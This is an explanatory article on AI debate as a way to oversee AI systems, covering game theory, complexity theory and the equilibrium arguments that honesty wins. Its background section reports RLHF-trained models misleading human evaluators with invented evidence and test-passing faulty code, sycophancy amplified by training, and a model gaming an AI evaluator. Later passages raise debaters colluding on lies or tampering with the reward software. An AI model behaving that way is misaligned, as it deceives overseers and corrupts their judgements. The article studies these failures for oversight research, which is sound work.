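# Equilibrium Arguments for Honesty in AI Debate and How They Were Revised

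## Background: zero-sum games, proof checking and answers too hard to judge

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue before a judge who is weaker than either of them, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, and supported this with an analogy to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Later researchers found cases where the argument fails and changed the rules of the game in response. The original argument and its revisions both use a few definitions from game theory and complexity theory, and both respond to a weakness in how developers now train language models.

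### Rewards for answers that look right

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating. This rewards answers that people approve of. On easy questions these are mostly the correct answers, but on hard questions people may approve of a wrong answer, and training then rewards it.

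Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap between human approval and correctness on two tasks with known answers, which were questions about a long passage and programming problems. They trained small language models with standard RLHF and recruited people to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs and 6 to 9 points more of the passage answers, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes. In one version of the passage task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, they had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence,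 and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. Some of this follows from the set-up, since three minutes is very little for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the programming models were rewarded for passing only the two easiest tests.

More training can make a small bias in the ratings much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied models that agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised account of RLHF, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to

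π_base(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y)),

where π_base is the model before this stage of training, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the earlier model agrees with the user's mistake half the time, and the reward for agreeing is always one point higher than the reward for correcting. At β = 1 the trained model agrees about 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. The preference for agreement comes from the raters; optimisation multiplies it.

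An AI evaluator that replaces the human has the same weakness. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had found ways to make the evaluator answer "yes" to wrong solutions. Mixing in prompts with known answers prevented the collapse, even when they made up only 1% of the total, but this requires questions that somebody can already answer.

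Some answers are hard to judge even when their author hasn't been trained to mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete certificate in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. The others need a human reader, and Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found most or all of the papers hard to follow even for experts. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because no program like Lean can settle whether a merger is wise or a safety plan is adequate.

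Debate would add a second AI system to find the flaw and show it to the judge. Whether the rewards would then favour pointing out real flaws over inventing plausible ones is partly a question of game theory.

### Guarantees, dominance and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might meet. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss.

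In a toy exchange, Alice answers a question honestly or bluffs, and Bob checks the answer or lets it pass. The numbers are Alice's payoffs, and Bob's are the same with the sign reversed.

| | Bob checks | Bob lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 0 | 0 |
| Alice bluffs | −1 | 1 |

Honesty guarantees Alice 0 whatever Bob does. Bluffing risks −1, and bluffing some of the time risks a loss in proportion, so 0 is the most that Alice can guarantee. Bob, by checking, can hold Alice to 0. The two figures agree, and by John von Neumann's minimax theorem they agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

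max over Alice's strategies of (min over Bob's) = min over Bob's strategies of (max over Alice's).

The common figure is the value of the game. Under the theorem, players may randomise over their plans, and in some games they must do so to secure the value. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) introduces the subject with rock-paper-scissors. The value of that game is 0, and a player secures it only by choosing each throw with probability one third.

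A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative against every possible opponent, which is a stronger property than guaranteeing a certain payoff. Checking is dominant for Bob because it does as well as letting the answer pass when Alice is honest and better when she bluffs. Honesty guarantees Alice the value of the game but is not dominant, because against a Bob who lets everything pass, bluffing earns 1 and honesty earns 0. This matters for debate because a proof that an honest debater can guarantee some payoff against every opponent does not rule out that a liar does better against a weak one, and opponents are weak early in training.

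A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. One equilibrium is for Alice to answer honestly and Bob to check every time. If Bob instead checks with probability p, a bluff earns Alice 1 − 2p on average, so the pair is still an equilibrium as long as p is at least one half. Alice never bluffs in any equilibrium of this game, because any bluffing would give Bob a reason to check every time, and Alice would then do better by stopping. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) points out that in zero-sum games generally, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's strategy secures the value.

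In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, anticipating that a follower will see it and play a best response. If Alice leads in the toy game, committing to bluff brings a check and a payoff of −1, so Alice commits to honesty. Conitzer shows that the leader's best commitments in a two-player zero-sum game are the same as the Nash strategies, as long as the leader may commit to a randomised strategy. Without randomisation, the order of play can matter a lot. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who commits to a single throw loses to the follower's best response. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of equilibrium because its method for constructing a good challenger works only once the other debater has settled on a strategy.

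### Finding an answer, checking one, and perfect play

Complexity theory provides a way to describe how weak the judge is and how hard the questions are. Its basic distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million steps, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer.

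P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof may be to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates the difference with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer has only to look up 44,850 pairs. Finding the list is another matter: nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. (Strictly, the hard problem is the general one, in which the size of the group is part of the question.)

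Almost everyone in the field expects that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes that problem as a long-standing warm-up for P versus NP.

Irving and colleagues use the two classes as an analogy for supervision. They compare a judge who can work out the answer alone to an algorithm for a problem in P, and a judge who cannot produce the answer but can recognise a good one to the checker for a problem in NP. Many questions fit neither description, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to see.

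PSPACE covers much harder problems. It contains every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. A natural example is perfect play in a long game, such as Go with a limit on the number of turns. The first player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that, for every reply to that, and so on to the end of the game. With ten legal moves per turn and a hundred turns, there are 10¹⁰⁰ lines of play. A computer can check them one at a time, storing only the current line and a few notes on each position along it, so it needs little memory but an enormous amount of time.

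PSPACE contains NP, since a computer can try every candidate proof in turn and reuse the same memory. A long game seems to have no short proof of who wins, because a winning plan has to cover every reply the opponent might make and is usually far too long to read when written out in full. A spectator who knows the rules can still follow one game and count the score at the end. If both players are very strong, that result is good evidence about the whole tree of possible games.

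### Interactive proofs

A checker can do more if it can ask questions. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, an exchange between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with very little. The verifier follows the rules, but the prover may lie.

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see two colours gets this right every time. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier has good reason to believe that the balls differ in colour, despite being unable to see the difference.

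An interactive proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability. With a polynomial-time verifier, interactive proofs cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result that Adi Shamir completed. A verifier that cannot search the game tree can therefore confirm which side wins a long game by asking the prover random questions, but the prover needs enormous computing power.

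Debate has two provers with opposed interests, which slightly changes the meanings of completeness and soundness. Completeness guarantees that a debater defending a correct answer can win, and soundness guarantees that a debater defending a wrong answer can be beaten. Soundness in an ordinary interactive proof depends only on the verifier, but in a debate it also depends on an opponent who can expose the lie and does. A theorem can establish that such an opponent exists, but training still has to produce one.

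### From a winning strategy to a trained debater

"Honesty wins" can mean three things, each of which needs its own argument. It can mean that some honest strategy secures a good result against every opponent, that every equilibrium of the game is honest, or that training real systems leads to an honest equilibrium.

In the toy game, an honest strategy can secure the value of the game while dishonest equilibria survive. Suppose Bob's checks stop Alice from profiting by a bluff but never expose it, so that the −1 in the table becomes 0. Honesty still guarantees Alice 0, and 0 is still the value. But a bluffing Alice and a checking Bob are now in equilibrium too, because Alice gains nothing by turning honest and Bob would lose by letting the answer pass. Ruling out dishonest equilibria in a zero-sum game requires showing that every dishonest strategy has some reply that holds it strictly below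 the value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly.

Even then, training may not settle on honesty. In the original table every equilibrium is honest, but once Alice has become honest, Bob earns 0 whether he checks or not, so the rewards give him no reason to keep checking. If he starts checking less than half the time, bluffing again earns Alice more than honesty, and she may return to it until Bob relearns to check. Irving and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018, suggesting that debaters might learn honesty, forget how to defend against lies, and then lose to the next lie. They therefore listed honest equilibria and successful training as separate hopes, both conditional on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

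Training also tends to stop near an equilibrium rather than exactly at one, which may not be enough to ensure honesty. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than some small amount α by changing strategy. An Alice who bluffs in 5% of games against a Bob who always checks loses only 0.05 per game on average, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium for any α of 0.05 or more, even though Alice sometimes lies. The size of the penalty for lying therefore matters, as well as whether there is one. A protocol that makes honesty optimal by a tiny margin may give training only a very weak signal to favor it.

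## The 2018 debate game and the claim that honesty wins

Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate grew out of attempts to break hard questions into smaller ones that a language model could answer honestly. In a debate, the two sides break the question down as they argue, with each reply narrowing the dispute to a smaller part of the question until the judge can settle what remains.

### The rules

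Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Alice and Bob both see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge needs to be told how to pick a winner, for example by choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters choose their own sides, so neither has to defend a lie. Developers need the full debate only for training. Afterwards, they can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

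Because human time is limited, a second model can learn to predict the judges' verdicts, as in RLHF. This model can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If a question concerns more material than a person can read, the debaters reveal small pieces of it. Those pieces have to be genuine, since a debate about a coin toss, for example, is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

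### One line of argument for a whole tree

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's certainty is a poor signal to stop, because the judge might have felt certain after hearing "Bali" and again after hearing about the passport.

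This exchange leaves out most of the considerations relevant to the choice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) includes a larger tree of possible debates about the same holiday. In another branch, Alice objects that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. The judge sees only one branch but can learn about the others from it because the debaters chose it. If Alice is good at the game, she raised the objection most likely to succeed, so when her passport objection fails, the judge can infer that the heat objection would have failed too. The same reasoning applies to Bob's choice of replies. How reliable these inferences are depends on how well the debaters can foresee which lines of argument would win.

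It also depends on some unusual conventions. If Alice responds to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska and she has conceded the point. A debater needs to refute only one of an opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any unanswered. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unnatural. A judge who has just seen a weak point exposed as misleading may still believe the moving one that came with it. Cases built from many pieces of weak evidence need a further convention. Debaters state how confident they are in each piece, and an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated that confidence.

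### The central claim and three hopes

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope that every Nash equilibrium is honest, that self-play, in which copies of a system learn by playing each other, settles near one of these equilibria, and that the debaters there are about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures.

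None of this follows logically from the central claim. The paper's one theorem, about problems in PSPACE, assumes optimal play and a judge who makes no mistakes. Later papers stated the claim precisely, but for debates with different rules. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats each question as a separate zero-sum game, in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy on each question.

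The hope about capability matters because developers may not adopt a method that makes their systems worse. Irving and colleagues warned that this hope could fail because arguing for an answer may take more capacity than knowing it, and because human verdicts arrive far more slowly than feedback from a simulated environment. When they announced the proposal, they added that debate uses more computation than training a system to answer directly, so developers could choose methods that need less computation but are less safe. But they also argued that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that a strong system may need to do it anyway. They doubted that answers nobody can explain are worth having.

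### What has to be true for a lie to lose

Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer. To beat her honestly, Bob has to know what is wrong with it and be able to explain the flaw to the judge within the limits of the debate. The judge then has to recognise it as a flaw, and the reward has to follow the verdict. If any of these conditions fails, the wrong answer can still be rewarded.

Bob may not know the flaw if Alice is much more capable than he is. Self-play largely removes this worry, since the same network can play both sides. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which should make a deliberate lie easy to detect, though perhaps no easier to refute. Equal strength doesn't help if the flaw is too hard for either debater to find, which later became the main objection to the 2018 game. It also doesn't help if a false claim is easier to support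 than to attack. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states the required assumption in terms of "defeaters", meaning explanations of why a proposal or argument is bad. Every bad argument must have a defeater, every bad defeater must have one too, and training must produce debaters who can find them.

It can be harder for a debater to explain a flaw to the judge than to recognise it. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first error is in Lemma 23.8, Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to check this inference without understanding its terms, much as one can see that "all A are B, and this is an A" implies "this is a B". Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about the procedure. It also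 relies on reasoning that can be divided into steps of this kind, but people routinely use concepts they can't formalise and weigh evidence in ways they can't fully describe.

Some flaws can't be traced to a single step. In a simulation with random noise, a dishonest Alice could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Bob would have no bad step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

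When a debate is too short to settle the question, the honest answer is to say so. The judge should reward this answer only if the debater can defend it, since otherwise "nobody can know" would win every debate. Developers can easily notice when debaters plead ignorance too often, but may not notice when they claim to know something they should have admitted they didn't.

A judge can also hear a flaw pointed out and reject the refutation. People tend to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If the judge already believes Alice's falsehood, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier of the judge's abilities, with a threshold. Above the threshold, debaters win by correcting the judge's biases, and below it they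 win by exploiting them. The paper offers this only as an intuition, and the threshold may vary a lot between questions. The researchers also tried some informal debates about theoretical computer science, with experts arguing before lay judges. In one, even the layperson present throughout chose the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert didn't know about and so never corrected. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions along the way.

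It is also unclear how a judge should treat claims that nobody challenges. In the discussion of *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), Christiano proposed that the judge assume the debaters could have defended every unchallenged statement if pressed. He acknowledged that this assumption is false early in training. abramdemski raised a different problem, which appears late in training. If Alice has learned to give the best answer and Bob has to give a different one, Bob is nearly always wrong. A judge who knows this will favour Alice before reading the debate, so Alice has little reason to justify what she says. The honest equilibrium would therefore undermine the judging it depends on. Participants suggested hiding which debater answered first, or asking yes-or-no questions and assigning the sides. The 2018 rules let both debaters give the same answer, which removes the pressure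 on Bob to lie, but the debaters learn nothing from a debate in which they agree.

Finally, Bob must gain by exposing the flaw. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* uses an example to show how a seemingly sensible change to the rewards could prevent this. Suppose Bob would otherwise win half the time. Pointing out a subtle flaw raises his chance to 55% if the judge follows the point, but one time in ten it leaves the judge confused. If confusion means a draw, Bob wins 49.5% of debates and loses 40.5%, so he does better by pointing out the flaw than by keeping quiet. If the designers penalise both debaters for confusing the judge, he still wins 49.5% but loses 50.5%, so he does better by keeping quiet. Rewarding both debaters for seeming honest has a similar problem, since they could agree on a consistent pair of lies.

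*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes the opposite. A debater would earn one point for a convincing rebuttal and lose two for being convincingly rebutted. Points add up over the debate, so a debater caught in a lie does better to concede than to keep lying. Honesty is an equilibrium under this scheme, but there may be others, because honest arguments are no safer than dishonest ones if every argument has some false rebuttal that convinces the judge. The two-to-one penalty also means that a debater can expect to gain points by challenging a lie only if the challenge is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be rebutted in turn. After discussion in the comments, the author conceded that the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring to a zero-sum game.

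A strictly zero-sum reward also has weaknesses. When only winning counts, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble, like a Go player who starts a large fight in a losing position. The gamble might be a search for a subtle and important argument, or a misleading claim with a small chance of working. Graded scores would discourage gambles that worsen the average result, but they make the judge's task harder. A sufficiently capable debater might also tamper with the software so that both sides win forever. Irving and colleagues hoped that the opponent would expose any such attempt, but said they were somewhat uneasy about relying on this.

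### Debating a handwritten digit

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, and could choose which pixels to show but not lie about them. The judge picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

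| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest wins, liar commits to a digit in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Honest wins, liar does not commit | 59.7% | 74.4% |

The experimenters ran nine games for each image, one for each possible lie, and counted the image as an honest win only if the honest debater won all nine. Irving and colleagues attribute the improvement to the contents of the images, since a picture of a 5 is likely to contain more pixels that distinguish it from a 6 than pixels that make it look like one.

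Commitment accounts for much of the result. In the version without it, the liar won whenever the judge guessed wrong, so it could change its lie to suit the pixels already revealed. Speaking order mattered there too. With six pixels, the honest side won 81.5% of games when the liar went first and 67.4% when the honest side went first.

Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The honest debater could identify a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules prevented it from revealing that spot.

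The experiment supports the claim that honesty wins, but under favourable conditions. The debaters couldn't fake evidence, and one was assigned to be honest. They were also search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so the results show how strong play fares against a fixed judge, but not whether training would produce such play.

### When optimal play favours the truth

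In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of debate and used a generalised pixel game as their main example. In the model, chance selects a state of the world, which both debaters know. They choose answers simultaneously, then argue in turn, and the higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome. The debate error is the distance between that outcome and the true answer. A debate is "ε-truth promoting" if the error is at most ε in every Nash equilibrium and every possible world, so a single equilibrium with a larger error is enough to fail the standard.

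Their example, feature debate, describes the world as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, which play the part of pixels. The question asks for some quantity f, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the features. Each argument reveals one feature. Claims about features are always true, because the judge could check and punish a false one. After N rounds each debater has revealed N features, and the judge forms a belief b, the expected value of f given everything revealed. The judge calculates correctly but ignores the fact that the debaters selected the evidence. Alice's payoff is

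|b − Bob's answer| − |b − Alice's answer|,

and Bob's is the same with the sign reversed.

The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to push b up, and the other tries to push it down. Speaking last helps. Let L be the final belief under optimal play when the debater pushing down has the last word, and H the final belief when the debater pushing up has it. If a coin toss decides the order, the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H. The debate error in that world is the distance from the truth to the further end of this interval, so it is at least half of H − L. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the speaking order as a practical test. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. Irving and colleagues had suggested a similar test, asking for the judge's opinion after each statement and distrusting a debate in which it still swings at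 the end.

If f depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and every optimal answer is correct. With one more feature, this guarantee can fail. Suppose that each debater has five turns, the question is whether six particular features all equal exactly 1, and they do. The judge considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, so an unseen feature is almost certainly not exactly 1. Alice can reveal only five of the six features, and Bob reveals irrelevant ones, so the judge still believes the answer is "no". The best answer for both debaters is therefore "no", which is wrong and gives an error of 1, the largest possible.

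Other questions leave the judge undecided or easy to sway. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of six yes-or-no features are "yes", and each feature is equally likely to be either. The judge then gives "odd" a probability of one half until all six features are visible. The best answer for both debaters is one half, which gives an average error of ½. If instead the judge expects "yes" to be rare and the features keep turning out to be "yes", each newly revealed feature switches the judge from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other, and the last speaker wins.

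A liar can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions where an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix cancel out in the judge's initial estimate. When Bob reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harsher version, she needs several turns to answer each objection and runs out of them before she can make her own case.

Two kinds of question fare better. In one, the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the answers of unconnected people to a survey. Their strengths add up when the judge's belief is expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. Each debater plays their N strongest arguments, the speaking order makes no difference, and there is a single optimal answer:

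final log-odds = prior log-odds + N strongest arguments for − N strongest arguments against.

The error comes from the arguments left out of the debate, and there can be many. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the false side has five arguments of strength 1, and the true side has fifty of strength 0.3. All the arguments together give log-odds of 15 − 5 = 10 for the true side, which is near certainty. If each side presents only five, the log-odds are 1.5 − 5 = −3.5, and the judge gives the true side about a 3% chance of being right. Independence makes a debate's outcome stable, but a short debate can still favour a side with a few strong arguments over a side with many weak ones.

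In the other favourable case, there is a known limit on how much each feature can affect f. Suppose f varies by at most L across all worlds, with at most half of that due to the first feature, a quarter due to the second, and so on, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. After N rounds, the debate error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is √N rounded down. That is L/32 after 25 rounds and L/1024 after 100. Whatever the opponent does, an honest debater can guarantee this bound by revealing the most important digits in order. Few real questions come with such a ranking of features by importance.

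Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that feature debate leaves out an important part of the 2018 game, because its debaters can't make claims about the whole and challenge each other on the parts. Irving and colleagues had relied on such claims in an informal game among people, in which a judge who couldn't see a photograph had to decide whether it showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. When the honest side identified a cat's green eye, the liar had to call it a blade of grass and then explain why there was no green above or below it. The dispute narrowed until one pixel could settle it, and the honest side usually won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cautions against reading much into this result, because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, and an AI might not.

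Challenges also change the hard cases in the model. When Bob falsely denies that all six features equal 1, Alice can demand that he name one that doesn't. The judge checks only the feature he names, and Bob loses because it equals 1.

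## What the PSPACE theorem proves about debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei used complexity theory to estimate how much challenges between debaters can help a weak judge. They replaced the human judge with H, a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false, and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. They then asked which yes-or-no problems a debate would settle correctly if both debaters played perfectly.

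### One quantifier for each statement

A judge working alone computes H(q) for a question q and can solve problems in the class P. Irving and colleagues compare this setup to supervised learning, in which a model copies answers that people can already give.

Now suppose Alice speaks once, offering some evidence x for the judge to check, such as a list of 300 people who are all friends with one another. If she plays perfectly, the judge says "yes" exactly when suitable evidence exists, written ∃x H(q, x). The problems that can be solved this way are those in NP, and the setup is analogous to reinforcement learning with a single agent.

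If Bob may reply with a statement y, trying to make the judge say "no", Alice needs an x for which the judge says "yes" whatever Bob replies. The condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, Alice wins by naming a destination x for which no alternative y is better. The judge can therefore end up with the best destination overall while only being able to compare two at a time.

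Each further statement adds a quantifier, "there exists" for Alice and "for all" for Bob.

| Debate | Condition for "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | H(q) | P |
| Alice speaks once | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| n statements, n fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| Number of statements polynomial in the length of q | the same, with more quantifiers for longer questions | PSPACE |

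The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose Alice picks a bit x, Bob picks a bit y, and Alice wins if the judge says "yes", meaning the bits are equal. Bob wins if Alice speaks first, because he can pick the other bit, but Alice wins if Bob speaks first, because she can copy him. The judge makes the same comparison both times, but when Alice speaks first the statement being debated is "some x equals every y", which is false, and when Bob speaks first it is "every y has some x equal to it", which is true.

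The classes ΣₙP make up the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists expect every level to contain problems that the level below does not, but nobody has proved this, just as nobody has proved that P and NP differ.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The last row of the table is Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper. For any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves L.

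The proof takes a few lines. By a textbook result, any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of statements n such that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

Let Alice choose the values that follow each ∃ and Bob the values that follow each ∀. If the formula is true, Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on until H outputs 1. If it is false, then its negation is true:

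∀x₀ ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … ∀xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 0.

This describes a winning strategy for Bob. The side with the correct answer can always force a win, so completeness and soundness both hold with no probability of error.

The proof is mostly a textbook result that uses repeated halving. A program with S bits of memory has at most 2^S possible memory states, so if it ever stops, it must do so within about 2^S steps, because otherwise it would return to an earlier state and loop forever. Alice claims that the program ends by printing "yes", and defends this by writing down what the memory contains halfway through the run. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the memory contents at the midpoint of that half. After about S rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. With 100 bits of memory, a run could last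 10³⁰ steps, but the debate needs only about 100 rounds. The theorem limits the memory to polynomial size because Alice has to write down its contents, but it lets the running time grow exponentially. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* later used the same halving with less powerful debaters.

### Counting the primes up to 100

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting all the primes below a very large number. The same debate works for the primes up to 100. There are 25, but Alice says there are 26 because she has counted 91. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. In the table, (50, 100] means the numbers above 50, up to and including 100.

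| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 100] | 26 | 25 | 15 in (0, 50], 11 in (50, 100] |
| (50, 100] | 11 | 10 | 6 in (50, 75], 5 in (75, 100] |
| (75, 100] | 5 | 4 | 2 in (75, 88], 3 in (88, 100] |
| (88, 100] | 3 | 2 | 2 in (88, 94], 1 in (94, 100] |
| (88, 94] | 2 | 1 | 2 in (88, 91], 0 in (91, 94] |
| (88, 91] | 2 | 1 | 1 in (88, 90], 1 in (90, 91] |
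| (90, 91] | 1 | 0 | none: the judge checks 91 |

The last range contains only the number 91. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, so it is not prime, and Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and tested one number.

Hiding the extra prime elsewhere, for instance by claiming 16 primes up to 50, would not have helped Alice. Two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so if her total is false, either at least one half is false and Bob can pick it, or the halves do not add up to the total and the judge sees the error at once. If Alice says 25 and splits it truthfully, Bob has no false half to pick. Since Alice is guaranteed to win by telling the truth and Bob can beat any false total, she states the true count in every equilibrium of this game.

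The judge's work grows slowly as the range of numbers grows. There are about 10⁹⁰ numbers of up to 300 bits. A debate over that range takes 300 halvings, and the judge still tests only one number at the end. The fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10⁴⁵ steps.

Bob, however, had to know more than that 26 is wrong. He had to know that (50, 100] contains 10 primes and not 11, that (75, 100] contains 4 and not 5, and so on down to 91. If he had tossed a coin each time, he would have reached 91 in one game out of 64, and in the other 63 Alice would have ended up defending a true count. Bob can count the primes up to 100 himself, but with 300-bit numbers he would need the true counts for ranges that no computer can search. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, is about what goes wrong when he doesn't have them.

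### Older results on competing provers

The theorem is much older than AI debate. *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, by Drucker, credits it to Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer, whose work on "alternation" began in 1976 and appeared in full in 1981. In their model, each choice a program reaches as it runs belongs to one of two players, and the program accepts its input if the first player has a winning strategy. Such programs, when limited to polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall had essentially shown in 1976 that a fixed number of rounds gives the corresponding level of the polynomial hierarchy. The 2018 paper added the idea of using these results as a basis for supervising AI.

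Shamir's result on interactive proofs also covers PSPACE, with a single prover and no opponent. Drucker describes a single-prover proof as a debate in which the second player speaks at random. In the prime-counting game, a random Bob misses Alice's error 63 times in 64. Shamir's method avoids this problem by rewriting the claim as a statement about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the prover gives a wrong polynomial, it differs from the correct one almost everywhere, and a check at a random point is likely to expose the error.

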